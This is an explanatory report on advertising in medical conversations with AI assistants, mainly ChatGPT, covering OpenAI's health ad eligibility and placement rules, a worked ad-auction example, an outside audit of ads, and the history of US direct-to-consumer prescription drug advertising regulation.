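# Health advertising inside medical conversations with AI assistants

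## How health advertising reaches a conversation with an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions in ordinary language and keeps track of the conversation. People describe symptoms to it, paste in lab results and ask whether a pain is worth a trip to the doctor. Some assistants now show ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. By 21 October, when the company published *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries.

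OpenAI approves health advertisers case by case, and its *Ad policies* (2026) generally prohibit healthcare ads outside the United States. The United States is also one of the very few countries where drug companies may promote prescription medicines to the public as well as to doctors, a practice called direct-to-consumer advertising. Most of what follows is therefore about the United States.

### How many people ask

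The largest figures come from OpenAI itself. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that healthcare made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide and that over 40 million people a day had healthcare questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026), which announced a feature that lets Americans connect their medical records to the assistant, gave a weekly figure of more than 300 million people. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported that the weekly figure in January was 230 million, so the number grew by about 30% in half a year.

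These counts may be too high. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users overall, but says that total can count one person more than once if they have several accounts, devices or browser cookies. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* discussed this problem in December 2026. If the health figure uses the same method, it overstates the number of people by an unknown amount.

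Surveys avoid the double counting. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. PBS reported that in a late February poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, about three in ten adults had sought health information from AI tools in the past year, while about eight in ten had asked a doctor or another professional. For most people, then, the assistant supplements medical care rather than replacing it.

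Some of the Pew answers are especially relevant to advertising. A well-placed ad could sway the 15% who use a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor, in either direction. Another 18% bring up matters they are uncomfortable talking about. And 22% use chatbots for health partly because the information costs little or nothing, and ChatGPT's free plan is one of its two plans that carry ads.

Health and medicine was the most common of 28 main subjects in *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations collected from 65,689 American adults between July 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified each conversation's main subject, and 10.2% were about health and medicine. The share rose to 22% when the researchers counted every conversation about health, including emotional support. About a quarter of this broader group were questions about a symptom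 or a condition. Health's share of conversations peaked at around five and six in the morning, when few doctors' surgeries are open. Over the year, 49% of participants had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. The participants volunteered, so these percentages may not hold for the whole country.

### Where the advertising can go

An advertiser can reach these people in three ways, which differ in how the assistant's language model is involved with the ad.

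The simplest form is the *ad card*, a labelled paid placement beneath or beside the answer. The model writes the answer, and a separate system picks an ad that the advertiser prepared in advance. ChatGPT's ads take this form. Microsoft has shown ads in its chat assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023. In 2024, Google began placing ads around AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in May 2025 it announced ad tests in its conversational AI Mode.

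With *in-answer promotion*, the model writes the promotion into the answer itself. In *Advertising in AI systems*, Wu and Bao (2025) describe an answer as depending on the user's message and the material the model draws on, which can include its own knowledge, retrieved documents and search results. If someone pays to add sponsored text to that material, the answer also depends on who paid. Wu and Bao call the result a generative advertisement, in contrast to a static one, which looks the same to every viewer and stays separate from the answer.

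A medical case in their paper shows why the distinction matters. A person lists some symptoms, and the assistant reasonably replies with a list of remedies. If one remedy is there because its maker paid, the reader cannot tell, since it has the same form, tone and apparent purpose as the rest. In-answer promotion is also harder to check than an ad card, which an inspector can compare with the rules. The promotion differs in each conversation, so the inspector may never be able to reproduce the version that misled somebody.

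The notation also lets us define fairly exactly what OpenAI promises as *answer independence*: for a given message and given material, *y* should be equally likely whichever ad appears below it, or if no ad runs. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT cannot, by default, see the ads on the user's screen. The ad, however, does depend on the conversation. If a user has personalisation on, OpenAI lists the model's own responses among the signals it may use to choose ads, so an answer that mentions acid reflux can help bring up an ad about it.

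An ad reaches the model only when the user selects "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu to ask questions about it. The advertiser's text then becomes part of the conversation, though OpenAI says that advertisers have no influence on the replies.

In the third route, the company uses *chat data to target ads elsewhere*, for example in a social media feed. A company can do this while keeping a promise to show no ads in the chat. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It said it would leave health topics out of the ad targeting.

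Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, took none of the three and announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. All these positions are as of the dates given, and companies change them. OpenAI, for example, revised its ad policies seven times between March and November 2026.

### Kinds of health ad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines three kinds of prescription drug ads by what they disclose, according to StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians.

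A *product-claim ad* names a drug and describes what it is for. It must give the drug's brand and generic names, at least one FDA-approved use, and the most significant risks, and it must present risks and benefits in a balanced way. Companies do not need the FDA's approval before they run one.

A *reminder ad* names a drug but leaves out what it treats. It usually says "Ask your doctor about" followed by the brand and generic names. Because the ad makes no claim of benefit, it does not have to list risks, but the FDA does not allow the format for drugs that carry a boxed warning, the agency's most serious kind. Reminder ads are meant for people who already know the drug. When an ad for a reflux drug appears beneath a chat about heartburn, however, even a reader who doesn't know the drug can probably infer its use from the conversation.

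A *help-seeking ad*, or disease-awareness ad, describes symptoms or a disease and urges people to see a doctor, without naming a drug. It typically names a drug company, which often sells a treatment for the condition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency, usually oversees these ads instead of the FDA. But if the ad points to a particular drug, the FDA treats it as a product-claim ad, and all the requirements for those ads apply.

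Much health advertising is for things other than prescription drugs, such as over-the-counter medicines (whose ads the FTC also oversees), supplements, home tests, wearable devices, dental and eye care, clinics, hospitals and health insurance. These products and services get less attention in the debate about drug advertising, but they account for nearly all health advertising in ChatGPT. The categories that OpenAI may approve in the United States include supplements, medical tests, hospitals and urgent care, health insurance and disease-awareness campaigns. They do not include prescription drugs, so drug companies would reach ChatGPT users through disease-awareness, or help-seeking, ads.

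### How ChatGPT picks an ad

Suppose a man has had heartburn for several weeks and asks ChatGPT what he can do about it. The assistant asks about his meals, sleep and medicines, and explains acid reflux, in which stomach acid flows back into the gullet. Two messages later, he adds that he has had trouble swallowing, and that bread and meat seem to stick on the way down.

Heartburn alone is common and usually harmless, but trouble swallowing is an *alarm symptom*, which calls for prompt medical examination because it can be a sign of serious disease. The cause may be scarring from long-standing reflux that has narrowed the gullet, inflammation, or, less often, cancer. Doctors will generally want to look inside the gullet with a camera. A good assistant would respond to his third message by telling him to get examined soon, and would stop discussing which antacid to try.

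Whether he sees any ads depends first on his account. OpenAI shows them on the Free plan and on Go, its low-cost subscription. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts have no ads, and neither do Temporary Chats, which do not use or update the assistant's memory. OpenAI also excludes accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18, based on stated age and on a prediction from signals such as the hours of use and the topics discussed. A Free user can turn ads off without paying, but then gets fewer messages and loses some tools. If none of these exceptions applies to the man and he lives in the United States, health ads are at least possible.

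Advertisers prepare their material before the conversation starts. According to *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's introduction for advertisers, each one supplies a name and logo, a headline, a short text, an image and a landing page (the web page that opens when someone clicks the ad). Advertisers can also add *context hints*, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where the product might be relevant. A supplement seller might write "heartburn after meals". Context hints are looser than the exact phrases a company can often buy in search advertising, because they guide the matching but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

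Each advertiser also sets a maximum bid, per thousand views if it wants to be seen or per click if it wants visitors. OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 per click. An advertiser can instead ask the system to aim for conversions, such as purchases. In some of these campaigns it still pays per click, but the system targets people who are likely to do more than click.

OpenAI's ad system then compares the available ads with the subject and apparent intent of the current conversation, using each ad's text, its landing page and the advertiser's hints and targeting choices. It can also use general location and language. An ad chosen this way is a *contextual ad*. If the man has ad personalisation on, the system may also use his past interactions with ads and, depending on his settings, his past chats and the memories ChatGPT has stored about him. The ad is then a *personalised ad*. Switching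 personalisation off does not remove ads, and it would make little difference here because the system can still match ads to the heartburn he describes in the current chat. OpenAI does not use medical records that users connect to ChatGPT, or conversations that draw on those records, to target ads.

If several ads fit, an auction decides. OpenAI calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction and gives no formula. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid *b* by a relevance score *q*, the ad with the highest product wins, and its owner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

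price = (*b*₂ × *q*₂) / *q*₁

where 1 marks the winner and 2 the runner-up. With invented numbers, the auction beneath the heartburn conversation might look like this.

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | $4.00 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Reflux-awareness campaign | $3.00 | 0.7 | 2.10 |
| Supplement seller | $5.00 | 0.4 | 2.00 |

The hospital wins and pays 2.10 / 0.6, or $3.50 for a click. The supplement seller came last despite having the highest bid, which is the intended effect of the weighting. But a high enough bid can still overcome low relevance. If the supplement seller raises its bid to $6.50, its product becomes 2.60, and its ad takes the space under the answer despite being the least relevant of the three. It then pays 2.40 / 0.4, or $6.00 for a click.

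OpenAI says that it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes" and aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. The outcomes that an ad system can observe are clicks and purchases, and none of the signals OpenAI lists is a judgement about whether a product suits the person's condition. A supplement that promises relief tonight may well draw more clicks than a hospital's endoscopy clinic, so the auction could rank ads perfectly by its own measure and still put the medically worst one first.

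The winning ad appears below the answer, labeled as sponsored and visually separated from it. OpenAI committed to both the label and the separation in its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. Only one ad unit appears at a time. The man can hide it, report it or ask why he is seeing it. The advertiser gets totals for views, clicks and spending, but not the conversation. If the man messages the advertiser through the ad, the advertiser will see what he writes there.

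Judging by product category alone, any of the three ads could appear beneath the answer to his third message. The supplement ad would give him a reason to wait another few weeks, directly under advice not to wait. The hospital offers roughly what the answer recommends, and its ad might do him some good by leading to a quick appointment, even if a nearer or cheaper clinic would have served him as well. The drug company's campaign is harder to judge, because the company rightly tells him to talk to a doctor but also tells him he has reflux, which nobody has established yet. Whether OpenAI would run any of these ads also depends on whether its system classes his questions about heartburn as a sensitive personal health conversation, where the company's placement rules forbid ads.

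## Which conversations are closed to advertising

OpenAI has separate *eligibility rules*, which govern who may buy ads and for what products, and *placement rules*, which govern which conversations may carry ads. A health ad has to pass both. If the placement rules close a conversation about heartburn to ads, no one can advertise there, whether an approved hospital or a garden furniture shop.

ChatGPT could accept health ads without showing ads in health conversations, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI's ad policies, which the company last updated on 20 November 2026, include rules on both.

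### Which health advertisers OpenAI accepts

Healthcare is a restricted category. An advertiser needs OpenAI's approval to promote a regulated medical product or to claim that something prevents, diagnoses or treats a condition. In the United States, OpenAI may give that approval for nine categories:

- hospitals and urgent care
- health insurance
- dental care
- eye care and vision products
- medical tests and diagnostic products
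- medical devices, wearables and apps for consumers
- dietary supplements
- cosmetic procedures, if they are minimally invasive
- disease-awareness campaigns, if they don't argue for a policy

Drug companies can apply to run disease-awareness campaigns, but not to advertise their prescription drugs, because OpenAI has no application category for drug brands. OpenAI bans experimental therapies and high-risk procedures by name, but not prescription drugs.

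No category covers over-the-counter medicines either, including antacids, which have a recognised use in treating heartburn. Dietary supplements have their own category, although they can go on sale in the United States without their makers first proving to the FDA that they work. OpenAI prohibits unsupported health claims and ads for diet pills and detox programmes. But it may accept supplements that major retailers widely sell as ordinary wellness products, provided the ad makes no medical claim, and it doesn't limit that allowance to the United States.

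OpenAI also refuses all ads from government bodies, including public service announcements. A state health department therefore could not pay to tell people with heartburn when to see a doctor, although a drug company could pay to tell them about reflux disease.

### How the rules changed

In February 2026, OpenAI promised not to run ads near health topics and excluded ads for health products "at this time", according to Information Age's *OpenAI criticised as ads arrive in ChatGPT*. Under these two rules, someone asking about heartburn would see no ads of any kind, and a hospital couldn't advertise anywhere in ChatGPT.

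OpenAI changed its rule on ad placement first. It published version 1.0 of its ad policies in March. According to the changelog for version 1.1, dated April, it then stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice, but still blocked them in those it considers sensitive. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared the policy page with an archived copy from 29 April and also found new wording on eligibility that allowed OpenAI to approve healthcare advertisers case by case. OpenAI confirmed to Marketing Brew that it had made its placement policy more precise.

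The April change is probably the most important in the changelog because it reversed the default. Previously, ChatGPT's ad system only had to detect that a conversation involved medical advice to withhold an ad. Now it can show an ad in such a conversation unless it also detects something sensitive. Sensitive content is harder to detect, and when the system misses it, the user can see an ad that would previously have been withheld.

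Eligibility opened further in July. On the 16th, *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare* (Horst, 2026) relayed guidance from StackAdapt, a company that helps marketers buy ads, that hospitals, health insurers, disease-awareness campaigns and several other kinds of health advertiser could now ask for review. OpenAI's published policies did not yet reflect this, so for a time at least, some advertisers knew more about the rules than users could find out. Version 1.3, also dated July, then set out the eligible categories and markets.

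Most of the later revisions dealt with other subjects, such as housing and legal services. In version 1.7, released in November, OpenAI returned to ad placement and explained how it judges context. Its safeguards take into account the subject of the conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A conversation can stay open to ads after a passing reference to a sensitive subject, and it can be closed to them even if it is framed as educational or fictional. OpenAI described the update as a clarification of existing policies, so it may already have been applying these tests.

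### Three descriptions of the same boundary

Anyone who wants to know whether ads can appear in a health conversation can find three answers from OpenAI, and they differ.

In its February announcement, OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Read literally, this rules out ads in any conversation about health, including one in which a student asks how the stomach makes acid.

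OpenAI's help page for users lists "personal health" among the sensitive topics that ads may not appear near. Under that wording, ads could appear near the student's question but not near any conversation about somebody's own health, however minor the complaint.

The OpenAI ad policies are narrower still. Under the heading "Mental and personal health conversations", they close conversations about "a sensitive health condition involving a user, their family member, or a close friend". The heading is about as broad as the help page, but the description beneath it adds the words "sensitive" and "condition", and either could allow ads in conversations about an ordinary complaint. A separate entry on personal vulnerability covers a "real person" in serious difficulty and gives a serious health condition as one example, so it would cover a colleague's cancer even if the colleague is not a close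 friend.

The table applies each wording as literally as possible to the same six conversations.

| Conversation | February announcement | Help page | Ad policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How does acid reflux damage the gullet? | Closed | Open | Open |
| Which of these antacids is cheaper? | Closed | Probably open | Probably open |
| I've had heartburn for several weeks | Closed | Closed | Unclear |
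| I have heartburn, and now food sticks when I swallow | Closed | Closed | Probably closed |
| What can I cook for my mother, who has diabetes? | Probably closed | Unclear | Unclear |
| In my novel, a man has trouble swallowing | Closed | Probably open | Unclear |

The February wording is the easiest to apply, but it matches current practice the least. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out in August that OpenAI had updated the announcement three times without correcting that wording. In OpenAI's defence, the sentence begins "During our test" and appears in the part of the post with the original February date.

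The help page is harder to defend. Its answer to whether ads will appear in sensitive chats is "No", and it gives personal health as an example. A person with several weeks of heartburn would reasonably think this covers them, but under the ad policies it might not.

### Cases near the boundary

One added detail can turn the question about antacid prices into a medical one. On its own, the question concerns a purchase and discloses no illness, and an ad would seem to do little harm. But people who buy antacids usually have heartburn, and someone who adds that they've been getting through a packet a week since the spring has described a symptom that a doctor ought to hear about. Patients often mention important facts in passing like this, so a rule that gives less weight to passing references will sometimes discount the sentence that matters most.

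The man from the previous section is a harder case. His first message is plainly about his own health, and his heartburn is central to it, but OpenAI doesn't define "sensitive", so it's unclear whether heartburn counts. It doesn't if the word means embarrassing or stigmatised, as with HIV or addiction, and it usually doesn't if the word means serious, so an ad could well appear beneath the first answer.

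His third message, about trouble swallowing, ought to close the conversation to advertising. But the rule's wording refers to a health *condition*, and he has only symptoms so far. A system that looks for the names of serious diseases would catch a person who writes "I have cancer of the gullet" but could miss one who writes that bread keeps getting stuck. The rule would then work better for people who already have a diagnosis and a doctor than for people still deciding whether to see one, even though an ad is more likely to change what the second group does.

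Even if the system handles the third message correctly, he may already have seen an ad under the first. The placement rules also don't cover whether a closed conversation can be used to personalise ads in a later, open one. If it can, he might ask for dinner recipes the next day and see an ad chosen partly because of his heartburn.

The diabetes question involves a family member's illness, which the policy expressly covers, but its main subject is dinner. When OpenAI launched ads, it gave the example of a useful ad for a meal kit or grocery delivery shown to someone researching recipes. A grocery ad would be harmless here too, but an ad for a supplement that promises to "support healthy blood sugar" might not be, particularly if the mother took the supplement instead of her medicine. OpenAI's placement rules can't allow one and block the other, because they close a conversation to every ad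 or to none. If the child then mentions a sore on the mother's foot that won't heal, which in diabetes can lead to an amputation, the conversation should be closed to all ads.

OpenAI is right not to let a fictional framing decide whether a conversation is closed to ads. Some people who ask about a character in a novel, or about "a friend", are asking about themselves, perhaps because the subject frightens or embarrasses them. The text alone usually doesn't show whether the writer is a novelist or a patient. Closing a real novelist's conversation loses one ad, while leaving a patient's conversation open puts a sales message beneath a description of an alarm symptom. That is a good argument for closing both, which OpenAI's wording allows but doesn't require.

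### What a small error rate would mean

OpenAI has to make these judgements automatically. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questioned how a language model could tell which topics are sensitive among billions of highly personal questions. The model will certainly get some wrong, and how many depends on the number of conversations as well as its accuracy.

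The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate of ChatGPT's performance. Suppose that people on ad-supported plans have 20 million personal medical conversations a week that the placement rules should close, and that the system misses 2% of them:

20,000,000 × 0.02 = 400,000

So 400,000 medical conversations a week would be open to ads. Not all of them would carry one, since an advertiser still has to want the space. But the starting figure of 20 million may be low, since OpenAI puts the number of people with health questions at more than 300 million a week.

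OpenAI could make the system stricter, but that would also close more conversations that have nothing to do with health. Suppose there are a billion of these a week. Halving the miss rate to 1% would protect another 200,000 medical conversations. If it also wrongly closed an extra 1% of the non-health conversations, OpenAI could no longer sell ads in 10 million of them, or 50 for every additional medical conversation protected. How strict to be is therefore partly a commercial decision, even if everyone involved wants to protect patients.

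The misses would also be hard to find. In this example, 400,000 of the roughly one billion open conversations are missed medical ones, or about 1 in 2,500. A reviewer who checked 10,000 open conversations at random would expect to find four. To measure the miss rate properly, the reviewer would have to start with conversations known to be medical and count how many the system left open.

The measured error rate would still depend on how OpenAI defines a sensitive conversation. If weeks of heartburn don't qualify, an ad beneath that conversation wouldn't count as an error, so a narrower definition would lower the rate without removing any ads. The system would probably make most of its real errors in conversations that don't look medical at first, such as a shopping question with a worrying detail in the middle.

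OpenAI concedes in its ad policies that "no review system is perfect", but it gives no miss rate. It says it uses monitoring, user reports and other signals to find ads that break its rules. It can review an advertiser, an ad and a landing page in advance, and it sends some of those decisions to human reviewers. But an ad is paired with a conversation only while someone is chatting, so OpenAI has to check that pairing live. User reports are a weak backup, because people can report an ad for appearing in the wrong conversation only if they know that conversation should have been free of ads.

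OpenAI is developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two outside firms that check for advertisers where their ads run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The pilots concern brand suitability, meaning whether a conversation is good for the advertiser's image. OpenAI also lets qualifying advertisers list "Negative Phrases" to meet their own placement requirements. A cautious hospital might use them to avoid conversations about certain symptoms. A supplement seller would have less reason to, since people with those symptoms may be its customers.

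### An audit of commercial prompts

The largest outside test so far comes from SE Ranking, which makes software for search marketing. The company ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, with data from 23 July, and recorded ChatGPT's answer to each one and any ad beneath it (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). The prompts covered 20 subject areas, with about 2,500 in each.

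Ads appeared on 25.94% of all the prompts and on 28.69% of those that SE Ranking classed as healthcare. In the company's earlier audit of Google's AI Mode, the healthcare figure was 2.64%.

The audit can't show that ChatGPT broke its own rules. The prompts were commercial, closer to asking about antacid prices than to describing trouble swallowing, and the placement rules don't bar ads from a conversation just because it concerns a health product. As Search Engine Journal noted, SE Ranking didn't publish the list of prompts, so nobody else can check whether any of them described a personal illness. Deda also cautions that the data measure how often ads appear, not the policy decisions behind them. The audit recorded only one answer per prompt, so it couldn't show what happens when a conversation turns serious at the third message.

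The comparison with Google is also weak. SE Ranking had originally chosen the keywords because they triggered text ads in Google, and it collected the two sets of data 23 days apart. The AI Mode figure for healthcare is based on only 91 ads from 36 advertisers. It may be so low because Google left healthcare out when it announced ads in AI Mode in 2025. Horst dates the first reports of a small US test of healthcare ads to June 2026, the month SE Ranking collected its Google data. The gap may therefore reflect who could buy ads from Google more than how carefully either company places them.

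The audit shows that health was no longer closed to advertising. Ads were slightly more common on healthcare prompts than on prompts in general, and only 5% of the healthcare ads were off-topic, compared with 14.35% of ads overall. SE Ranking tested relevance by comparing each ad's similarity to its own prompt with the similarity of randomly paired ads and prompts. These results are compatible with the current ad policies but hard to reconcile with the February announcement.

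SE Ranking sells a tool that tracks ads in ChatGPT and AI Mode, and Deda's report ends by promoting it. That may help explain why the audit covered what advertisers care about, but it's no reason to doubt the counts. Testing the placement rules would mean running scripted conversations about personal symptoms, introducing an alarm symptom at a set point, and recording whether the ads stopped.

### Hospitals as advertisers

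Hospitals have already begun to advertise under these rules. On 24 November 2026, WebMD Ignite, a marketing company for healthcare organisations, announced a service that plans and runs ChatGPT ad campaigns for American health systems. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the company developed the service with OpenAI and has started a cardiology campaign with a leading academic medical centre. The campaign is testing different ad versions, locations and "eligible conversational contexts". OpenAI has the final say on who can advertise, what the ads contain and where they appear, and it bars ads from sensitive personal health discussions.

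It isn't obvious which conversations that leaves for a cardiology department to advertise in. A question about which local hospitals do the most heart valve repairs would probably be eligible, and one about chest tightness when climbing stairs should not be. But most people who ask the first question have a heart problem or a relative with one, and they may well mention it in their next message.

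They are also the people a cardiology department most wants to reach. An ad beneath a general question about exercise will mostly reach people who don't need a cardiologist. Horst, writing for healthcare marketers, puts researching symptoms or conditions first in a list of moments when AI advertising could reach prospective patients. The conversations most valuable to a health advertiser therefore tend to be among those OpenAI has promised to keep free of ads, or close to them. OpenAI decides which conversations are closed to ads, and it earns advertising revenue only from the ones it leaves open.

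## How the United States came to allow drug advertising to the public

US law would allow OpenAI to carry ads for prescription drug brands, but the company refuses them. Congress gave the FDA its powers over drug advertising in 1962, when drug companies advertised mainly to doctors. Congress never passed a law to open such advertising to the public. Instead, the FDA adapted its rules as companies turned to new audiences and media.

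### Rules written for doctors

In 1962, Congress moved oversight of prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA. It did so in a law passed after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The law also required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it.

The law didn't forbid advertising to the public, but it made a drug "misbranded", and so illegal to sell, if an ad for it left out certain information. The most important item was a *brief summary* of the drug's side effects, contraindications (circumstances in which a patient shouldn't take it) and effectiveness.

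The FDA set out the details in regulations during the 1960s, including the requirement of fair balance between risks and benefits. Print ads had to contain the brief summary. Radio and television ads had to state the drug's major risks, in what the FDA calls the *major statement*, but could omit the brief summary if the company made *adequate provision* for people to get the full labelling. This exception dates from 1969, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026).

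These rules suited advertising to doctors. Medical journals had room for a page of small print, doctors could understand it, and most had a reference book of drug labelling.

In the early 1980s, a few companies began advertising to patients. Merck promoted its pneumonia vaccine in *Reader's Digest* in 1981, and in 1983 Boots ran a television commercial for Rufen, a prescription form of ibuprofen, that emphasised its low price. The FDA had no explicit rules for such ads, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants to ban them. In 1983, the agency asked companies to voluntarily suspend the ads while it studied the question.

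The FDA ended the moratorium in September 1985 with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It had concluded that its existing rules protected consumers well enough, so ads to the public would have to meet the same requirements as ads to doctors.

The brief summary requirement allowed consumer advertising in magazines, where a company could print the summary on the next page, but kept most of it off television. Reading the summary aloud would have taken far longer than a normal commercial. Companies could possibly have avoided this by making "adequate provision" for viewers to get the full labelling, but the FDA hadn't explained how to do that for an audience of millions. They could still run help-seeking and reminder ads, which don't need a brief summary, and by the mid-1990s reminder ads were appearing on television.

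### The 1997 guidance

In August 1997, the FDA issued draft guidance on how to make adequate provision in a broadcast ad. A company could direct viewers to a website, a toll-free number, a print ad running at the same time, and their doctor or pharmacist. The agency finalised the guidance in 1999. Commercials could now name a drug, say what it treated and describe its main risks within about a minute.

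The FDA's 1997 guidance made a 28-year-old exception practical for ads aimed at the public. The regulation hadn't changed, although HHS, the health department that includes the FDA, now says the agency "established a loophole" that year.

Spending on consumer drug advertising rose quickly, though it had already been rising. The table combines figures from Public Citizen and Vogt (2005), *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*, a Congressional Research Service report.

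| Year | Spending on consumer drug ads | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | about $150 million | Public Citizen |
| 1996 | $791 million | Vogt |
| 1998 | about $1.3 billion | Public Citizen |
| 2003 | $3.2 billion | Vogt |
| 2024 | $8 billion | Public Citizen |

If the two sets of figures are comparable, spending grew more than fivefold in the three years to 1996, before the guidance, and then fourfold in the next seven years. The earlier growth started from a very small base and involved much less money, but it suggests that the market was already developing before 1997. The figures are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would reduce the increase between 1998 and 2024 from about sixfold to about threefold.

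Even after drug advertising became common on television, drug companies spent much more on promotion to doctors than on advertising to the public. According to a government audit cited in FDA testimony to Congress, promotion to doctors made up more than 80% of promotional spending in 2001.

Spending has since shifted toward digital ads. Drug companies spent $6.9 billion on television ads in 2025, 4% less than the year before, and $18.7 billion on digital ads, 21% more, according to *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026). The digital figure alone is more than twice Public Citizen's total for 2024, so the two sources must be counting different things. Rijo's figures come from VAB, a trade group for television advertising, and are more useful for showing the direction of change than for extending the table.

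### Sixteen years to define "clear"

The next major change came after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Merck had advertised the drug heavily, and doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients. In March 2005, Vogt reported that a growing number of health professionals thought consumer advertising might have made recent drug safety problems worse.

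Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which left consumer advertising legal but required television and radio ads to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". Congress also told the FDA to set standards for meeting that requirement. The agency proposed them in March 2010, in *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2010), but took another 13 years to finalize them.

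Citeline's *Rx Drug TV Ads Must Present 'Major Statement' Simultaneously* reported that the final rule would appear in the Federal Register on 21 November 2023, which fits the October 2023 date on the FDA's economic analysis. Public Citizen dates the rule to December 2023. Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) calls it a 2024 rule, perhaps because companies had to comply in November 2024.

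The rule has five standards. An advertiser must describe the risks in language that consumers readily understand, and the speech must be as loud, clear and well paced as the rest of the ad. A television ad must give the risks in speech and text at the same time, a requirement added in the final version. The text must be easy to read, and nothing else in the ad may interfere with understanding during the major statement of risks. Citeline noted that companies may still use creative elements during the major statement, even upbeat music.

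The 2007 law also gave the FDA power to review television drug ads before broadcast. The agency published draft guidance in 2012 but never proposed the rules needed to put the power into effect, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Bipartisan Push for FDA “Pre-Review” of DTC Drug Ads*. Most companies therefore send an ad to the FDA when it first runs. If the agency finds a violation, it can ask the company to stop, require a corrective ad or go to court, but by then people have already seen the ad.

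### The reversal since September 2025

On 9 September 2025, President Trump ordered HHS to increase the risk information in drug ads and directed the FDA to enforce existing law. Trump's *Memorandum on Addressing Misleading Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2025) argued that these ads can mislead people about risks and benefits, favour medicines over lifestyle changes, and give expensive drugs an advantage over cheaper generics.

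The same day, the FDA announced that it was sending thousands of letters to drug companies. Most were general warnings, but about 100 were what it called cease-and-desist letters, a number its commissioner, Marty Makary, later gave as 108, according to RAPS's *FDA cracks down on drug ads, promises to end adequate provision 'loophole'* (2025). A week later, the agency had posted 35 warning letters and 40 untitled letters, which are milder (Levy and Wicks, 2025, *FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*).

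HHS says enforcement letters fell from over 130 a year in the late 1990s to three in 2023. The FDA, counting only warning letters, gives one for 2023 and none for 2024. But by November 2026, Rijo had reported 212 warning letters, 98% of them about digital channels, mostly the drugs' own websites.

The FDA's evidence for the crackdown was weaker than its announcement suggested. The agency cited a 2024 review for the claim that all of drug companies' social media posts mention benefits but only 33% mention potential harms. Levy (2025), in *FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads*, traced that figure to a study of posts from 2013 and 2014. Another figure, on ads that fail the fair-balance guidelines, came from a study of YouTube videos posted during one month in 2009. Levy is a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, a firm that advises drug companies, but data this old are still weak evidence for a claim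 about advertising in 2025.

In its April 2026 budget request, the agency also asked Congress to let it treat a drug as misbranded if a consumer ad creates a misleading impression of the drug's approved uses or effectiveness, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

### The plan to end adequate provision

The most far-reaching part of the plan is to remove the adequate provision exception. Broadcast ads would then have to include the full brief summary, as print ads do.

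At first, the FDA reportedly aimed to have a draft by the end of March 2026, though the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Plausible Options for a FDA Rulemaking on Rx Adverting* warned that the date might slip. The date did slip, and in early July the government listed the rule, "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", in its agenda of planned regulations, with a proposal due in December 2026. The FDA expects the rule to cost more than $100 million a year.

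As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign that the FDA had published the proposal. On 11 November, Zywicki (2026) described it as "still in the early stages" in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*. Publication would only begin the formal process. Latham & Watkins expects 60 to 90 days for public comment, and Radio Ink, in *FDA Moves Closer to Rule That Could Push Pharma Ads Off Radio*, expects a final rule to take a year or more. Lawyers expect companies to challenge it in court. Until a final rule takes effect, advertisers can still use adequate provision.

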